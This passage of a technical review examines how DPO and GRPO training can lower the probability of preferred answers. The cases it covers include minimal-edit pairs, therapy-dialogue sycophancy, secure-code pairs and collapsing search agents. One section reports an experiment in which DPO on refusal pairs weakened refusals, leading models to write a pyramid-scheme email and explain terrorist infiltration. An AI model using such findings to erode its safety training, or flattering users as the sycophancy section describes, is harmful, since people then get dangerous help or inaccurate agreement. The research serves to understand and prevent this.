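It follows from the way a model turns logits into probabilities. Pushing down a token lowers its logit, but it also raises the logit of every other token in proportion to that token's probability. The favourite therefore gets the largest boost. Take four tokens with probabilities of 70%, 20%, 9% and 1%, and apply one large step, with a step size of 1, directly to the logits:

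| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 80.3% | 59.5% |
| B | 20% | 13.9% | 28.0% |
| C | 9% | 5.6% | 11.3% |
| D | 1% | 0.2% | 1.2% |

D had a probability of only 1%, but pushing it down raised A's probability by ten percentage points, most of which came from B and C. Pushing down A instead spread its probability over the other tokens. For a small step, another token gains only if its probability plus that of the rejected token exceeds the sum of the squares of all the probabilities, which is 0.54 here. When the rejected token is unlikely, its probability adds almost nothing, so only a dominant token can gain.

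Ren and Sutherland argue that this is a particular risk for preference data that people or other models wrote, because the model being trained often assigns both answers a low probability. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) describes the same risk for models that process images and text, and attributes it to "easy negatives", rejected answers that the model has already learned to avoid. The DPO loss is small for pairs with these answers, but the push against the rejected answer can still be large enough to disturb training. The effect is not specific to DPO. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) points out that machine unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a model, and some reinforcement learning methods also push answers down.

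To test the idea, Ren and Sutherland trained small Pythia and Qwen models on 5,000 preference pairs from Anthropic-HH or UltraFeedback. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the log-probabilities of many other texts, including paraphrases of both answers and unrelated sentences. Almost everything they tracked became less likely under DPO. Paraphrases of the preferred answer fell faster than the preferred answer itself, but more slowly than paraphrases of the rejected one. This suggests that a lost answer does not reappear in other words, at least for the rewordings they tried.

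The lost probability went to the model's most likely tokens. At each position in the preferred answer, the researchers took the model's most likely token, given the preferred text up to that point. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data, faster than the preferred answer's log-probability had risen during SFT (from −130 to −90). These tokens need not form a sensible answer when put together, so the rise shows that the model's predictions became more concentrated, but not whether its text got better or worse. The researchers suggest that this concentration may explain why some models start repeating phrases after preference training.

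Razin and colleagues object that squeezing can't be the whole explanation for falling preferred answers, because DPO pushes the preferred token up while pushing the rejected one down. When both tokens compete for the same position, the proportional changes to all the other logits cancel, so only the logits of the two tokens in the pair change. In the example, preferring C to D with the same step size would raise C from 9% to 21% and lower A to 61%. The preferred token can't fall in this setting, which again assumes a frozen hidden state. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) still builds on the fixed-feature setting and notes that several effects found there also appear in fine-tuning real language models.

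The objection is convincing for one-token answers. In longer answers, the upward and downward pushes act on predictions that follow different text after the first word that differs, so they no longer cancel exactly and squeezing can contribute. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that the effect becomes more complicated when both pushes and whole sequences are involved.

For the painkiller pair, pushing down "you can take it as usual" would favour whatever the model already tends to write about alcohol. If that is a warning in different words, users lose nothing, but if the model usually skips the subject, it will skip it more often.

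Ren and Sutherland also propose including the rejected answers in the SFT round. The rejected answers are then no longer unlikely when DPO begins, so pushing them down causes less squeezing. Models trained this way did slightly worse than ordinary ones before DPO. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT preferred their answers in 69% of comparisons and Claude in 60%. The method suits data in which both answers are acceptable. In safety data, it would mean first teaching the model to give the unsafe answer and then relying on DPO to reverse that training.

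### The refusal experiment

Razin and colleagues then tested whether displacement could undo safety training. They took Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which their developers had already trained to refuse many harmful requests, and tried to make them refuse more. The prompts came from SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests. The researchers removed 15 prompts that lacked suitable human-labelled answers, then used 85% of the remaining 435 for training and the rest for testing.

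Each model wrote two answers to every prompt, and a second model judged whether each answer was a refusal. If only one answer was a refusal, it became the preferred answer. If both refused or both complied, a reward model chose the preferred one. The researchers then trained each model with DPO for one pass over its own pairs. With about 370 training prompts in batches of 32, this took only about a dozen updates.

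The share of training prompts that the models refused fell sharply:

| Model | Refusal rate before DPO | Refusal rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

The drops on the test prompts were similar. The data contained no harmless requests and no reward for being helpful, so the trade-off between refusals and helpfulness that often occurs in safety training can't explain this result. The drop for Llama-3-8B-Instruct means that the model complied with about 150 more training prompts.

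The likely cause is that more than 70% of the pairs consisted of two refusals, because both models already refused most of the prompts. DPO therefore had to make one refusal less likely in order to favour another. For example, one prompt was a request for an email that would draw retired women into a healthcare pyramid scheme. Both answers sampled from Llama-3-8B-Instruct were one-sentence refusals followed by an offer to help with something else. After training on pairs like this, the model wrote the email.

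Razin and colleagues compare this to training on "No" and "Never", where the probability went to "Yes". The comparison is plausible, but they did not trace the refusals to individual output vectors. Refusals also tend to be short and formulaic, so an update that makes two of them less likely may well do the same to most of the others. That would leave compliant answers among the main alternatives.

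Further runs link the drop to pairs in which both answers are of the same type. When the researchers trained only on pairs of two refusals, the preferred answers lost probability and refusal rates fell as they had on the full dataset. The same happened with pairs in which both answers complied, but this is weaker evidence because training on those pairs also rewards compliance, which could lower refusal rates by itself. Breaking ties at random instead of with the reward model made little difference, so the reward model's preferences among refusals did not cause the drop.

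The result also complicates the advice that follows from the squeezing effect. Ren and Sutherland expect fewer problems when the model being trained writes both answers, since it then gives neither a very low probability. Here the models wrote both answers, and refusals still fell. Sampling from the model avoided very unlikely answers but created another problem, because a model that usually refuses will usually produce two refusals.

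These were mostly same-type pairs, not minimal pairs. Some of the refusals shared much of their wording, as in the pyramid scheme case, but few pairs contrasted a safe answer with an unsafe one, and none came from editing a single sentence. The experiment is strong evidence that ranking one refusal above another can weaken refusals in general, but it did not test pairs like the two painkiller answers, which share most of their words and give opposite advice.

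### Three ways to prevent the drop

The researchers compared three remedies. The first added an SFT term to the DPO loss, which directly rewards a higher probability for the preferred answer. The second replaced the models' own answers with answers from SORRY-Bench that various other models had written and humans had labelled. Each pair contained one refusal and one answer that complied. The third kept only the 5% of the original pairs whose two answers were least alike, according to a score based on the model's hidden states.

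| Training | Change in preferred log-probability, Gemma-2B-IT | Change in preferred log-probability, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on the original pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO with an SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |
| DPO on the least similar 5% | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose more than with the SFT term |

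All three prevented the drop. Filtering raised refusal rates more than the SFT term did, even though the researchers had tuned that term's strength to maximize the refusal rate on the training prompts. Pairs with one refusal and one compliant answer tended to score as the least similar, so the filter removed most of the pairs with two refusals or two compliant answers.

The last row of the table is the most informative. The preferred answers lost almost as much probability on Gemma-2B-IT with filtering as without it, yet the model refused more often after the filtered run, while refusals collapsed after the unfiltered one. With filtering, refusals as a group became more likely even though the particular refusals in the data became less likely. A developer who watched only the log-probability of the preferred answers could not have told which run had increased refusals.

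Differences in learning rate and dataset size limit the comparison. The researchers tuned the learning rate, which sets the step size, separately for the human-labelled pairs and chose a value five times lower than for the original ones. Some of the difference between those two runs may therefore come from the smaller steps. The filtered run is easier to compare with the original because it used the same learning rate, but it trained on only 5% of about 370 pairs, which is fewer than 20. No run used an equally small random sample, so the benefit of choosing the right pairs is hard to separate from the effect of training on so few. Training less could explain why refusals did not collapse, but it is unlikely to explain why they increased. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, and refusal rates fell again when the researchers kept more.

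The same pattern held under IPO. The preferred answers became less likely after training on the original or filtered pairs, and more likely with the SFT term or the human-labelled pairs. Filtering again prevented the drop in refusals.

### Evidence from later work

The refusal result is widely known, but the evidence for it still comes mainly from these two models, both from 2024 and with at most 8 billion parameters. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* cites the 2024 finding to motivate a new training method but does not retest it. It repeats one of the original cases, in which Gemma-2B-IT at first refused to explain how a terrorist organisation could infiltrate a government agency, then complied after DPO.

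*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* also used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tracked the probability of the preferred answers throughout training, but the data consisted of summaries of Reddit posts. Such a test can show whether a new loss keeps good summaries probable, but not whether the model would still refuse a dangerous request.

The comparison in *Suan* is more relevant because it covers safety training, and its results differ, with DPO among the best methods on harmlessness. Results on the human-labelled SORRY-Bench pairs had already shown that DPO need not weaken refusals when each pair contrasts a refusal with a compliant answer. But *Suan* also reports that DPO's safety and writing quality both broke down on Gemma-2 at a $\beta$ of 0.01, a tenth of the value in the refusal experiment. A smaller $\beta$ requires a larger margin between the two answers,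 which leaves more room for the probabilities of both to fall.

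## What experiments with minimally edited answers found

Razin and colleagues concluded from their refusal experiment that developers should collect "sufficiently distinct" preferences. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) give nearly the opposite advice in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*. They argue that the two answers in a pair should differ as little as possible, so that the model learns only the intended difference.

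Two separately written answers usually differ in length, tone, layout and facts, and the preference label doesn't show which difference made one answer better. If the safe painkiller answer were also longer and more polite than the unsafe one, training could widen the margin by making the model wordier, without teaching it to warn heavy drinkers. When the warning is the only difference between the answers, training can't widen the margin this way.

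The two recommendations address different risks. Editing a single sentence makes the model less likely to learn the wrong difference, but the shared wording may lower the preferred answer's probability. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025), which describes a method for making language models safer, selects pairs by behaviour instead of wording. It keeps a pair only if the two answers' risk scores are far enough apart and the preferred answer is safe enough. The painkiller pair could pass this filter even though its answers have 40 words in common.

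### Revised answers against sampled ones

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tested their advice with Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions (CLAIR). They took 32,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer each one, and had GPT-4 Turbo, a stronger model, revise the answers. They told GPT-4 Turbo to act as a teacher who minimally improves a student's work, making it clearer, more correct and more engaging, and to copy everything that needed no correction. Each revision became the preferred answer in a pair, and the original became the rejected one. The researchers discarded revisions that broke the required format or changed the length too much, which left 29,000 pairs.

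They built three other datasets from the same prompts. In the first, GPT-4 Turbo picked the better of two answers sampled from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The second used existing UltraFeedback answers from other models, and about 80% of its preferred answers came from models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In the third, the stronger model wrote the preferred answer from scratch instead of revising the original.

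The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each dataset with five losses. These included DPO, SFT on the preferred answers, and two versions of a new "anchored" loss. One version pushes the preferred answer's probability up and the rejected answer's down. The other deliberately pushes both down, the rejected answer further. Each run made 18 passes through the data, with a test after every pass on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers. Before training, the model scored 41.45% on the June 2024 version of the benchmark and 40.5% on the August version. The table shows the change in percentage points, both for the best of the 18 tests and on average:

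| Preference pairs | Loss | Best, June | Mean, June | Best, August | Mean, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original and revision | DPO | +0.55 | −1.68 | +5.05 | +2.77 |
| Original and revision | Anchored, raises preferred | +7.65 | +2.93 | +5.95 | +4.39 |
| Original and revision | Anchored, lowers both | −1.05 | −5.22 | −1.20 | −3.61 |
| Two sampled answers | DPO | +4.00 | +0.56 | +5.20 | +2.71 |
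| Two sampled answers | Anchored, raises preferred | +4.65 | +0.02 | +5.35 | +2.19 |
| Original and unrevised stronger answer | DPO | −5.00 | −6.94 | −3.10 | −4.40 |
| Original and unrevised stronger answer | Anchored, raises preferred | −1.70 | −2.72 | −4.85 | −12.02 |

Training on the revised answers produced the best model in the study with one loss, but a model worse than the original with another. With DPO, the revised answers did worse than ordinary sampled pairs on the June questions and about equally well on the August ones. The case for minimal contrast in this experiment therefore depends heavily on using a loss that keeps the preferred answer's probability from falling.

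The loss that lowers the probability of both answers is the closest to a deliberate test of likelihood displacement. Training with it on the revised data made the model worse on both versions of the benchmark. The same loss worked best on the dataset whose preferred answers came mostly from weaker models, where it raised scores by up to 2.70 points on the June version and 4.80 on the August version. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues explain that lowering the probability of a preferred answer does little harm if the model already writes better ones, but is harmful if the preferred answer is an improvement on what the model writes. In a safety pair made by correcting an unsafe answer, the preferred answer is such an improvement.

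The researchers tracked 100 held-out pairs from each dataset during training. DPO at first behaved like the loss that makes preferred answers more likely, then for the rest of training like the one that makes both preferred and rejected answers less likely. The likelihood curves for the revised answers looked very similar to those for the unrevised stronger answers, but the benchmark results differed widely.

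The benchmark results are limited too, since none of the questions measure whether a model gives safe advice. The best score in each run is also biased upward, because it is the highest of 18 results on the test itself. The mean is more reliable, but under DPO the revised data lowered it on the June questions and raised it on the August ones, so even the direction of the effect depends on the questions. In the June version, the best model's score rose from 34.3% to 49.2% on the trivia questions but fell from 43.7% to 39.0% on those from MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects.

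### Contrast or better preferred answers

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues conclude that contrast is a major cause of the gains from revised answers. The theory and experiments in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) instead indicate that DPO's performance depends mainly on the quality of the preferred answers, and that making pairs more contrastive helps largely by improving that quality. Better preferred answers could therefore explain why revisions beat ordinary sampled pairs under the anchored loss, since a stronger model had improved the preferred answers only in the revision dataset.

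Answer quality alone can't explain the poor results with the unrevised stronger answers. SFT on those answers raised the August score by up to 5.05 points, compared with 2.70 for SFT on the revisions, so they seem to have been at least as good to imitate. But every loss that contrasted them with the original answers did worse than SFT. The unrevised answers also differed from the originals in style, structure and length, so the comparison shows that uncontrolled differences can hurt, but it doesn't show that the smallest possible edit is best.

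### Sycophancy in therapy dialogues

In *TD-DPO*, Lai, Lai and colleagues (July 2026) edited answers to reduce sycophancy, a fault closer to safety in which a model tends to agree with or please its user at the expense of accuracy. They trained models to act as therapists in conversations with autistic children. If a child claims that excavators have wings, a sycophantic model might agree and carry on, or it might follow the child to a new subject instead of returning to the question. The therapy in the study, applied behaviour analysis, requires the therapist to avoid both and to repeat or simplify the question.

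The researchers started from Chinese-language therapy dialogues and had GPT-4.1 replace the child's last reply with a factual error or an evasion. A therapist model then answered. If its answer was sycophantic, the researchers used it as the rejected answer, and GPT-4.1 edited it minimally to produce the preferred one. If its answer was sound, they used it as the preferred answer, and GPT-4.1 edited it to be sycophantic. An expert in autism intervention removed unsuitable pairs, leaving 912 for training and 182 for testing.

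The team used three open models. Each first went through SFT on therapy dialogues and then trained on the edited pairs. GPT-4.1 judged how often the answers to the test prompts were free of sycophancy:

| Training | Llama3-Chinese-8B | Yi-1.5-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 29.12% | 33.52% | 36.26% |
| SFT on therapy dialogues | 60.99% | 63.74% | 58.24% |
| Further SFT on the preferred answers | 67.04% | 73.62% | 68.12% |
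| DPO on the edited pairs | 78.57% | 79.67% | 86.81% |
| DPO with more weight on edited words | 88.46% | 89.01% | 92.31% |

GPT-4.1 had also written the edits, which could have biased its ratings, but a human expert's ratings of the DPO models were within two percentage points of GPT-4.1's. All three models did better with DPO than with SFT on the same preferred answers, so they learned something useful from the rejected answers. Training on edited pairs made the desired behaviour more common.

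To test whether small edits mattered, the researchers built a second version of the training data without telling GPT-4.1 to keep its changes minimal. DPO on the Qwen model scored 84.07% with this version and 86.81% with minimal edits, a difference of five answers on 182 test prompts. That difference could be chance, but the seven other training methods in the comparison also scored higher with minimal edits, by 1.10 to 4.95 points. This agreement is some evidence that minimal edits help, though the eight results are not independent because all the methods used the same two datasets and test prompts.

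### Longer and more repetitive answers

The fall in sycophancy came with damage to the writing. In response to the claim about excavators, the DPO model corrected the child but then asked "What type of machine is it?" over and over. Measurements on the Qwen model show that this was part of a wider pattern:

| Sycophancy test | SFT | DPO, minimal edits | DPO, free rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 9.54 | 17.76 | 19.20 |
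| Answers of 30 tokens or more | 2.20% | 10.44% | 10.99% |
| Repeated four-word sequences | 0.98% | 4.13% | 4.57% |

DPO with minimal edits also damaged answers in ordinary therapy dialogues in which the child had not been misleading, and a developer who measured only sycophancy would have missed this. Answers in these dialogues grew from 10.25 to 19.31 tokens, and repetition rose from 0.58% to 4.34%. The model also gave lower probability to the reference answers, raising their negative log-likelihood from 2.25 to 2.71.

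But free rewriting did about as much damage, so minimal edits were not the cause. The last column is less reliable, because the paper gives the same three figures for free rewriting on the sycophancy test and on the ordinary dialogues, probably through a copying error. The conclusion holds either way, because the figures are close to the minimal-edit results on both tests.

Lai and colleagues traced the long answers to the end-of-answer token, which a model produces when it has finished. They gave each model a complete reference answer and measured the probability that it would stop there. The probability was much lower after DPO than after SFT, and it stayed lower as the model kept writing.

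The analysis of shared wording by Yuan and colleagues suggests that the end-of-answer token may be one reason. Both answers in a pair end with this token, and because it always comes after the edit, it can lose probability in both. This would apply however much the answers differed elsewhere, which is consistent with free rewriting doing similar damage.

A simpler possible explanation is that DPO taught the model to prefer longer answers. The preferred answers averaged 16.26 characters and the rejected ones 12.78, and the gap was wider with free rewriting. Training on the same minimally edited pairs with SimPO, a related loss that averages the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens instead of adding them up, produced answers of only 7.94 tokens. In the CLAIR experiment, DPO also made answers longer, by an average of 966 characters with revised data and 341 with ordinary sampled pairs. Neither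 study separated the effect of length from that of the shared ending.

Lai and colleagues found more direct evidence that DPO disturbed shared wording. They compared ordinary DPO with their version, which puts more weight on the edited tokens, and measured how far each moved the model's predictions from those of the SFT model. Both methods changed predictions for the edited tokens by similar amounts, but ordinary DPO changed predictions for the shared tokens more. It also produced longer and more repetitive answers.

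One method, OTPO, did get worse with minimal edits. It gives more weight to parts of the two answers that are similar in meaning. With minimal edits, its average answer grew from 11.16 to 15.95 tokens and repetition rose from 0.59% to 1.93%. This fits the idea that pressure on shared wording causes the damage, because OTPO increases that pressure and minimally edited answers share more words. One result can't establish the cause, but it suggests the effect of minimal edits depends on how the loss treats the words the answers share.

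### How small the edits were

These experiments used "minimal" to describe the instructions given to the editing model, and the edits themselves were often large. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues measured the overlap between the two answers in a pair by dividing the number of tokens they share by the number that appear in either. They also measured the edit distance between the two answers:

| Preference pairs | Token overlap | Edit distance in characters |
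|---|---|---|
| Original and revision | 43.11% | 1,108 |
| Two sampled answers | 39.06% | 1,258 |
| UltraFeedback answers from other models | 18.05% | 1,203 |
| Original and unrevised stronger answer | 24.35% | 1,607 |

The revisions overlapped with the originals only four percentage points more than two independently sampled answers did with each other. By the same measure, counted in words, the two painkiller answers overlap by more than 80%, and they differ by at most 33 character changes.

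In one example from the CLAIR data, the edit went well beyond the error. A user asked how relevant "a restaurant in Paris" was to a table of five restaurants. The original answer gave the number of Paris restaurants as two in one place and three in another. Correcting the wrong count required changing only one digit, but GPT-4 Turbo also reworked the rest of the answer and added that Paris is a culinary capital. Its instructions were to make the text more engaging as well as correct, which may have led to flourishes like this.

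The therapy answers were shorter but no more similar to each other. Lai and colleagues measured similarity by edit distance and found an average of 37.11% for training pairs with minimal edits and 22.38% for pairs without them. Pairs that corrected a factual error reached 47.04%, while pairs that dealt with an evasion reached 26.42%, because the therapist had to return to a different subject. The fault also took up much of the answer. GPT-4o marked the smallest sycophantic passage in each of 503 faulty answers, and these passages covered 43% of the characters on average.

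Both studies therefore compared moderately similar answers with less similar ones. Neither tested pairs of long answers that differ in only one sentence, where the theory predicts the most conflict over shared words.

### Secure and insecure code

The closest test on safe and unsafe answers uses computer code, where a small change can open or close a security hole. *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (2025) used GPT-4o to write nearly 10,000 pairs of Python programs, one secure and one insecure, for the same task. It describes the two programs as nearly identical outside a few small regions but does not report their average overlap.

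The researchers trained four models and ran automatic security checks on the code they wrote. They also measured how often the models solved ordinary programming tasks on the first attempt:

| Model | Insecure programs, SFT | Insecure programs, DPO | Tasks solved, SFT | Tasks solved, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 29.3% | 27.5% | 50.5% | 51.1% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 31.1% | 29.9% | 36.5% | 36.2% |
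| Mistral-7B | 27.4% | 27.8% | 37.1% | 36.7% |
| Starcoder2-7B | 31.6% | 31.8% | 38.2% | 38.4% |

The original models had written insecure programs about 55% of the time, so SFT on the secure programs achieved nearly all of the improvement. DPO added almost nothing but did no visible harm, and SimPO gave similar results. The researchers think this is because the many irrelevant tokens dilute the signal from the few that determine security. They did not report how the probabilities of the secure programs changed, so the secure and insecure programs may both have become less likely without affecting these scores, or the training may have changed the models very little.

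A loss restricted to the tokens that differ had a much stronger effect, but it also led the model to produce answers that were neither the secure nor the insecure one. On Starcoder2-7B, this loss cut the share of insecure programs to 8.0%, but the model then solved only 27.4% of the programming tasks. Some of its output was incoherent or not valid Python, and security checkers can pass such code because they find no vulnerability in it. When the researchers added an SFT term for the remaining tokens of the secure program, the model solved 38.9% of the tasks and wrote insecure programs 11.4% of the time. The restricted loss had therefore lowered the insecurity rate partly by making the model write less working code.

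The same study supports the view that the quality of preferred answers matters, and that a small edit is useful only if it removes the fault. In GPT-4o's first drafts, 37.4% of the supposedly secure programs still had a security problem. One round of corrections reduced this to 12.7%. With the same loss function, Starcoder2-7B wrote insecure programs 30.7% of the time after training on the drafts and 11.4% after training on the corrected versions.

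*Teaching Your Models to Understand Code via Focal Preference Alignment* (2025) builds similar pairs outside safety by debugging programs step by step and labeling the working version as preferred over the one before it. It notes that most tokens in the two versions are identical, and changes DPO to focus on the critical tokens in the faulty version.

### Critique and revision

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) introduced another method that produces edited safety answers. A model answers a harmful prompt, criticises its answer according to a written principle, and then revises it to remove the harmful content. The original and the revision would make a natural preference pair, but the method uses the revisions for SFT, so the model learns to reproduce the safer answer without a direct comparison to the harmful one.

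*Constitution or Collapse?* (Zhang, 2025) repeated the process with Llama 3-8B and used DPO for the second stage. After SFT on 10,000 revised conversations, the model answered each harmful prompt twice, and GPT-4o chose the less harmful answer, so the DPO pairs did not contain the revisions either. In Zhang's example, about successful bank robbers, one answer declines to name any and the other warns against celebrating them. This looks more like a same-type pair than a minimal one.

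The final model gave harmful answers to 42% of harmful prompts, compared with 71% for a model trained only to follow instructions. Zhang gives no separate result for the SFT stage, so it is unknown how much DPO contributed to the drop. The final model also repeated polite closing sentences without stopping, much like the therapy model. Zhang attributes this to repeated emojis in the revisions used for SFT, but did not retrain the model on cleaned data, so DPO may have contributed too.

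## The same effect in reinforcement learning on groups of answers

DPO trains on a fixed set of answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers throughout training and receives a reward for the good ones. A widely used version is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 in its work on mathematical reasoning. GRPO doesn't use preference pairs, but each training step still makes some answers more likely and others less likely, so lowering the probability of a wrong answer can also lower the probability of a right answer that resembles it.

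### How GRPO works

For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, often eight. A scoring rule gives answer $i$ a reward $r_i$, such as 1 for a correct answer to a maths question and 0 for a wrong one. GRPO converts the rewards into advantages,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{s},$$

where $\mu$ is the group's mean reward and $s$ its standard deviation. The training step then raises the probability of every token in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for every token in answers with a negative one. The larger the advantage, the stronger the push, though a clipping rule limits how much a token's probability can change in one round. The model then writes new answers, and the cycle repeats.

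If two of eight answers are correct, each correct one has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The positive advantages total +3.46 and the negative ones −3.46, because advantages within a group always sum to zero. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) proves that with right-or-wrong rewards, GRPO amounts to preference training between the correct answers and the wrong ones. If all eight answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

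### Correct steps in wrong answers

One question in their data is how many prime numbers below 30 are odd, and the right answer is 9. In one wrong attempt, the model lists the primes correctly but ends its list of odd numbers at 27, so it misses 29 and answers 8. Most of this attempt is sound, but GRPO gives the whole answer a single advantage, so it penalises the words "prime", "odd" and "intersection" along with the wrong total.

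How much this hurts the correct answers depends on how far the gradients of individual tokens overlap. For a token $u$ in a correct answer and a token $v$ in a wrong one, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* approximates the overlap by

$$\langle e_u - \pi_u,\; e_v - \pi_v\rangle\,\langle h_u, h_v\rangle.$$

Here $h_u$ and $h_v$ are the hidden states from which the model predicts the two tokens, and $\pi_u$ and $\pi_v$ are its probabilities for all possible tokens at those positions. The lists $e_u$ and $e_v$ have a 1 for the token that appears and a 0 for every other token. If the result is positive, penalising $v$ also makes $u$ less likely.

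Suppose the hidden states are similar and only two tokens could come next. If both answers continue with the same token, and the model gives it a probability of 0.7 each time, the first factor is 0.18, so the penalty makes the correct answer less likely. At a probability of 0.99, the factor is only 0.0002. If the answers continue with 9 and 8, each with a probability of 0.5, the factor is −0.5, and penalising the 8 makes the 9 more likely. As with minimal pairs in DPO, the harm comes from shared wording that is hard for the model to predict.

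Deng and colleagues call the result lazy likelihood displacement. It occurs when training improves the objective but a correct answer's log-probability falls, or rises by less than a small threshold. The term is broader than likelihood displacement in DPO, which requires the log-probability to fall.

### Training on correct answers only

To measure the effect, the researchers sampled eight answers per maths question from three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters and kept the questions with both correct and wrong answers. For each question, they started from the original model, made one GRPO update on that question's answers, and recorded the change in the correct answers' log-probability. The correct answers to many questions became less likely on a DeepSeek model and only very slightly more likely on two Qwen models.

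The researchers then repeated the test with all negative advantages set to zero, so that the model learned only from correct answers. For many of the questions that had small gains before, the gains were now several times larger. The worst-affected questions tended to have wrong answers that were nearly right, or that gave the right result in the wrong format. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, however, the correct answers to some questions gained more when training included the wrong ones.

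Keeping the wrong answers gave higher scores in full training runs. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 19.10% on five maths benchmarks before training, 41.14% after GRPO and 39.84% after training on correct answers only. The 1.3-point difference is weak evidence, because about half of it comes from one question on AIME24, a 30-question test. But dropping the wrong answers clearly did not help, even though it had raised the probability of correct answers much more in the single-update test. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* acknowledges this gap between a model's confidence in particular correct answers and its ability.

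Penalties can also be useful on their own. *AGPO* (2026) describes an analysis by Zhu and colleagues in which penalising wrong solutions moved probability to the model's other solutions, in line with how likely the model already rated them. This made it more likely that at least one of several attempts would be correct. Such displacement is benign if the model can already produce good alternatives.

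### Weakening the penalty on selected tokens

Deng and colleagues therefore kept the wrong answers but weakened the penalty on the tokens that did the most harm. Their method, negative token hidden reward (NTHR), scores each token in a wrong answer by adding up its overlap with every token in the group's correct answers. If the score is above a threshold based on how strongly the correct answers support one another, NTHR multiplies the token's negative advantage by a factor below 1. In the single-update tests the factor was 0, which removed the penalty on those tokens.

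In these tests, the correct answers gained more probability with NTHR than with ordinary GRPO. Removing the penalty from the same number of randomly chosen tokens helped much less. A related score for whole questions also predicted which ones would show displacement. Of the ten questions on which the DeepSeek model's correct answers gained the least probability, five were among the ten with the highest scores, compared with fewer than two for a random ranking.

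The effect on average benchmark scores was smaller:

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with NTHR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 9.46% | 11.72% | 12.66% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 23.06% | 26.96% | 28.48% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 19.10% | 41.14% | 41.94% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, harder training data | 19.10% | 37.80% | 39.60% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.36% | 33.88% | 36.30% |

All five averages rose, but small tests strongly influenced them. On Qwen2.5-3B, the AMC score rose by 12.5 points, which accounts for the entire average gain. Scores on two larger tests, MATH500 and Olympiad, fell by 1.0 and 3.1 points.

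Displacement does not explain every failure to learn from correct answers. In *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, Chen, He and Zhao (2026) studied hard maths questions on which GRPO made no progress even though the model sometimes answered them correctly. They compared the gradients of correct and wrong answers and concluded that the two rarely interfered. They count opposing gradients as interference, which is right only if the gradients already include the sign of the advantage. If they don't, the gradients that interfere are those that point the same way.

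A second experiment avoids this difficulty by using SFT to train Qwen2.5-0.5B on correct answers from a larger model, with no wrong answers to lower their probability. The model improved on the other questions but still failed to learn these. Chen and colleagues attribute this failure to how the model represents the questions.

### Search agents that collapsed

The damage can be much greater when a model uses tools. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, reading the results, and searching again if necessary. With ordinary GRPO, all four models (3 or 7 billion parameters) collapsed within 300 steps, and the reward dropped to zero.

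Displacement began before training collapsed. In the run they describe in most detail, the log-probability of correct answers at first stayed flat while the reward rose, then declined steadily from about step 60 to step 120, although the reward was still rising and the gradients looked normal. The log-probability then fell sharply, the gradients exploded and training collapsed. Single-update tests on a 3-billion-parameter model showed the same deterioration. Between steps 120 and 140, an update made the correct answers less likely for more than half of the questions.

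Two factors made the problem worse. First, wrong answers increasingly began with a good search. By step 140, about 60% of them opened with a query that retrieved the same documents as a correct answer's query. GRPO penalised these queries because the final answer was wrong, and the probability of the first query fell faster than that of the text after it. Second, the retrieved text differs from what the model would write, so the model gave lower probability to whatever it wrote next, and more so with each round of searching. Unlikely tokens have larger gradients, so penalties on wrong answers had a larger effect, and each fall in probability made the next update more damaging.

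The proposed remedy, LLDS, adds a penalty when an update makes one of the model's actions, such as a query or a final answer, less likely. The penalty applies only to the tokens that lost probability, and only in answers whose advantage is zero or positive. Without it, one 3-billion-parameter model collapsed around step 200. With a penalty weight of 0.01, the model collapsed at about step 220, and with a weight of 0.2 it trained without collapsing.

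Average accuracy on seven question-answering benchmarks rose from 35.0% to 48.0% for the 7-billion-parameter base model and from 39.6% to 48.3% for its instruction-tuned version. The 3-billion-parameter base model improved from 31.2% to 36.0%, and to 44.0% when the penalty protected the final answer less than the searches. The increase to 44.0% is a relative gain of 41%, although the abstract gives 45.2%. The GRPO scores come from the best checkpoints before collapse, so part of the improvement probably reflects longer training.

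Deng and colleagues conclude that displacement causes the collapse. The order of events and the effect of the penalty's weight support this conclusion, but LLDS also restrains updates in general, so it could stabilise training for reasons unrelated to displacement.

### What carries over to safety training

A GRPO group for the painkiller question might contain six answers that warn heavy drinkers and two that reassure them. As with DPO, penalizing the two unsafe answers would also penalize the correct sentences in them.

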